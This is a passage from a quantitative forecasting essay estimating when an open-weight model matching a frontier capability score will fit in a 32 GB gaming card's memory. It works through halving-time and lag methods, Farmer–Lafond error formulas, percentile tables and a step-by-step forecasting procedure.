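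The starting size is the weakest of these assumptions. Moonshot raised the ability of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in three months without making it larger, so Kimi K3 can't have been using its parameters as well as possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be either, since Amazon Ergo came within 14 points of it on the Progress Index four weeks later with 1.1 trillion parameters.

The ECI match by Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in April 2026 shows how much the choice of starting model matters. A forecaster who started from Kimi K2 Thinking, with one trillion parameters, and used the densing law's 3.5 months would have predicted the match for March 2027, eleven months too late. Starting from the 235-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had almost the same score in July 2025 gives a wait of 8.9 months, compared with the actual 8.6. The lag method also did fairly well, since adding 6 to 12 months to o3's release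 gives October 2025 to April 2026.

This case suggests starting from the smallest model known to have reached the level, rather than the first to reach it. But it is only one case, and the better starting model is easy to choose in hindsight.

No smaller model is yet known to score 337, but a dense model trained as well as Kimi would probably need between 104 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters to match it. With 104 billion, the number Kimi uses per token, it should do no better than Kimi, and with 2.8 trillion it should do at least as well. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 540 billion, which would have to halve 3.75 times to fit on the card. At 3.5 months per halving, that takes 13 months and gives a date of December 2027, about three months after the end of the lag range.

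The same reasoning casts doubt on the early end of the lag range. To fit on the card by March 2027 at the densing law's rate, an equivalent dense model would have to start at about 86 billion parameters, fewer than Kimi uses for a single token.

### If the cards improve too

The target fixes the card at 32 GB. If the question were instead about the best gaming card on sale, the forecaster would need the version of the formula that allows for growing memory, with d for the halving time and h for the doubling time of the memory:

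wait = number of halvings ÷ (1/d + 1/h)

The two rates add, so whichever is faster dominates. A 48 GB card with room for 70 billion parameters, arriving in spring 2028, would mean that capacity had doubled about every 48 months since the RTX 5090 went on sale. The table compares that pace with the 22 months found for local AI hardware of all kinds, using all 6.1 halvings:

| Halving time d | Memory doesn't grow | h = 48 months | h = 22 months |
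|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 21 months | 20 | 19 |
| 6 months | 37 | 33 | 29 |
| 12 months | 74 | 59 | 48 |

Card growth at the slower pace saves about six weeks in the first row and more than a year in the last.

In the formula, memory grows a little every month, but memory on gaming cards has stayed the same for years at a time and then jumped. If the next card comes out in 2028, it can't bring forward an arrival in 2027. A forecaster whose estimated date falls before the next launch should leave h out.

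### How errors grow with distance

The tables so far treat the halving time as known and constant. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested what happens when a forecaster has to estimate a noisy rate from past data. They ran thousands of hindcasts, most from only six years of data, on the cost histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer.

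Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average change per year and n is a random shock. This model is a random walk, so shocks are permanent. If a factory fire leaves costs 10% higher this year, every later forecast starts from that higher level. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line and treat each year's deviation as temporary.

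A forecast τ steps ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate along the way, and the forecaster may have misjudged μ, a mistake that grows with every step. Adding the two gives the expected error:

expected squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a shock, estimated from the same data, and m is the number of past changes in the record. The τ term in the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks and would remain however long the record was. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, so it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K as well.

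The formula needs more than three yearly changes, because with exactly three the fraction's denominator is zero. The densing law's data run from February 2023 to April 2025, which gives only two yearly changes, so the method can't give a finite expected error.

Using quarters instead of years gets around this, with m = 8 for two years and m = 12 for three. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the formula, in multiples of one quarter's typical shock:

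| Forecast distance | Two-year record | Three-year record | Endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 quarters | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 quarters | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

Dividing a short record into smaller steps improves the estimate of K but not the estimate of the drift. The estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the points in between don't affect it.

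To turn the table into halvings, a forecaster needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with typical shocks of 0.24, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with shocks of 0.83. The densing law's rate is about 2.4 a year on that scale, almost three times that of the fastest technology in their data, so applying their relationship to it means extrapolating far beyond their data. The shallower of their two fitted curves gives shocks of about 0.7 halvings a quarter, and the steeper one gives nearly twice that.

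With the milder figure and a two-year record, the required size should halve six times in 21 months, with a typical error of about 2.9 halvings. That gives a range of about 3 to 9 halvings, or an average halving time between 2.4 and 6.8 months. The true number should fall outside this range fairly often, because 2.9 is a typical error, not a maximum.

Even this range may be too narrow. In the cost data, good and bad years tended to come in runs, and ignoring this made the predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. If AI progress also comes in runs, the error grows from 2.9 halvings to about 4.

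Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes for solar panels, which had become about 10% cheaper each year. They still estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Where the errors come from

Errors in measuring a score usually add the least uncertainty to the date. In Epoch AI's table, the best GPQA Diamond score for a model that fits on a gaming card rose from 36 in June 2024 to 74 in July 2025, or about three points a month. At that pace, a score that is three points too high moves the date by about a month.

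The choice of capability level can shift the date by more. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 between 58 and 66 on the then-current Intelligence Index, depending on which of five effort settings it used. The highest setting produces 11 times as many tokens as the lowest. The best models on a 128 GB laptop gained about 18 points a year on a related version of the index, so the 8-point gap equals about five months of progress. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5's scores on version 5 span 23 points across its settings. A forecast therefore has to name a score or a setting, because "the level of Fable 5.1" is too vague.

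Whether an open model has matched Fable 5.1 also depends on the test. According to Moonshot's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 70% of Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 67.7% for Opus 5.5. But on HLE-Diamond, a related test that Artificial Analysis uses, Kimi was 31 points behind Opus. If Kimi falls short of Fable 5.1 on the work a forecaster cares about, the halving-time method does not yet have an open model to start from.

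A small error in an estimated growth rate can become a large error in the forecast after a few years. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier gained 0.55 units a year on the scale behind the ECI, with a fairly tight 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into the length of task a model could do. The central estimate was 17 weeks of human work, but the interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

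Sudden jumps are harder to allow for because past data may not include any. In July 2025, a forecast extending the past year's trend for the 128 GB laptop would have put an index score of 33 in late 2028. The laptop reached that score the next month with the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120B, which used memory that had been idle.

The same trick won't work again on a 32 GB card that a dense model already fills, but another might. If developers found a way to keep half of a model's parameters on disk without slowing it down, the required memory would halve at once. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied also had breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Most of those technologies had histories of 10 to 40 years, though, so a single break had less effect.

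### From uncertain inputs to percentiles

A forecaster can get a range of dates by giving each uncertain input a distribution instead of a single value. Kumar and Manning (2025) did this in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast a different quantity, the number of AI models that will exceed the computing thresholds in European and American rules. They drew the growth of computing power, its division among models and the share used by the largest model at random from stated ranges. They forecast 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They also checked the method against known numbers from 2020 to 2023.

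They had two conflicting estimates of how fast computing power for AI grows, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They weighted the lower estimate three times as heavily as the higher one, said the weighting was subjective, and published the results for other weights. A forecast should treat the lag and the halving time the same way.

This forecast uses a median of 4 months for the halving time d, with a 10% chance that it is below 2 months and a 10% chance that it is above 8. The median is about the halving time implied by Qwen3.6-27B's improvement on gpt-oss-120B, and the spread is close to what Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for a two-year record. If the starting size is the full 2.8 trillion parameters, the median wait is 24.5 months, with an 80% range of 12 to 49 months.

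The starting size is uncertain too. Let the number of halvings have a median of 3.75, with an 80% range a factor of 1.6 either way. That corresponds to starting sizes from about 200 billion to 2.6 trillion parameters. The wait is the product of d and the number of halvings, so if the two are independent and both vary by multiples, their spreads combine like this:

(ln s)² = (ln 2)² + (ln 1.6)²

The combined factor s is 2.3. The median wait is 4 × 3.75 = 15 months, and the 80% range runs from 15 ÷ 2.3 = 6.5 months to 15 × 2.3 = 35 months.

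For the lag, take a median of 12 months and a factor of 1.5 either way, or 8 to 18 months. The last row pools the two methods by treating each as right half the time:

| Method | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time, from 2.8 trillion | November 2027 | November 2028 | December 2030 |
| Halving time, uncertain starting size | May 2027 | February 2028 | September 2029 |
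| Lag | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| Lag and uncertain starting size, half weight each | May 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |

Giving the lag three quarters of the weight moves the pooled median by only a month, to September 2027, but brings the 90% date forward to July 2028. The two methods differ mostly in how late they allow the model to arrive.

The lag and the halving time come from the same few families of small open models and largely from the same tests, so their rough agreement is not a reason to narrow the range. Even methods with less in common can make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with forecasts from Wright's law, in which they fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a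 similar amount.

Changing one input at a time, from the base of 15 months, shows which ones deserve more research:

| Input | Change | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 2 to 8 months | 7.5 to 30 months |
| Starting size | 200 billion to 2.6 trillion | 9 to 24 months |
| Room on the card | 25 billion instead of 40 billion, for answers of 20,000 tokens | 18 months |
| Card memory | Doubles every 48 months instead of staying the same | 14 months |

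Uncertainty about the halving time accounts for about two thirds of the spread on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about the starting size accounts for the rest and is much easier to reduce. If someone released a 500-billion-parameter model that scored 337, most of the uncertainty about starting size would disappear.

All of these dates assume that developers keep publishing weights. If there is an 80% chance that they do, and arrival is impossible if they stop, the pooled median moves to late December 2027 and the probability of arrival never reaches 90%.

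### A short procedure

1. **Fix the target.** Name the score, the index and its version, the card's memory, the shortest acceptable context and the lowest acceptable speed. For example: a score of 337 on Progress Index version 1, entirely within 32 GB, with 20,000-token answers at 20 tokens per second or more. That context length makes the target harder than the one in the calculations above, and should add two to three months.
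2. **Hindcast.** Apply each method to several earlier levels, using only what people knew at the time. Include levels that no small model has reached yet, or the waits will look too short.
3. **Run two methods.** Use the lag and the halving time, and work out what each would have to assume to give the other's date. Start the halving time from the smallest open model at that level.
4. **Widen the range.** About one hindcast in five should fall outside an 80% range. If more do, stretch the range until the share is right. If there are too few hindcasts to tell, stretch it anyway, mostly towards later dates.
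5. **State the conditions.** Write down what has to stay true, such as at least two developers still releasing models of this size, and give the chance of that separately.
6. **Set the test that will resolve it.** Say who will run the compressed model, on what hardware and by what date. Name a second index in case the first one changes, and decide in advance whether a score one point short counts.
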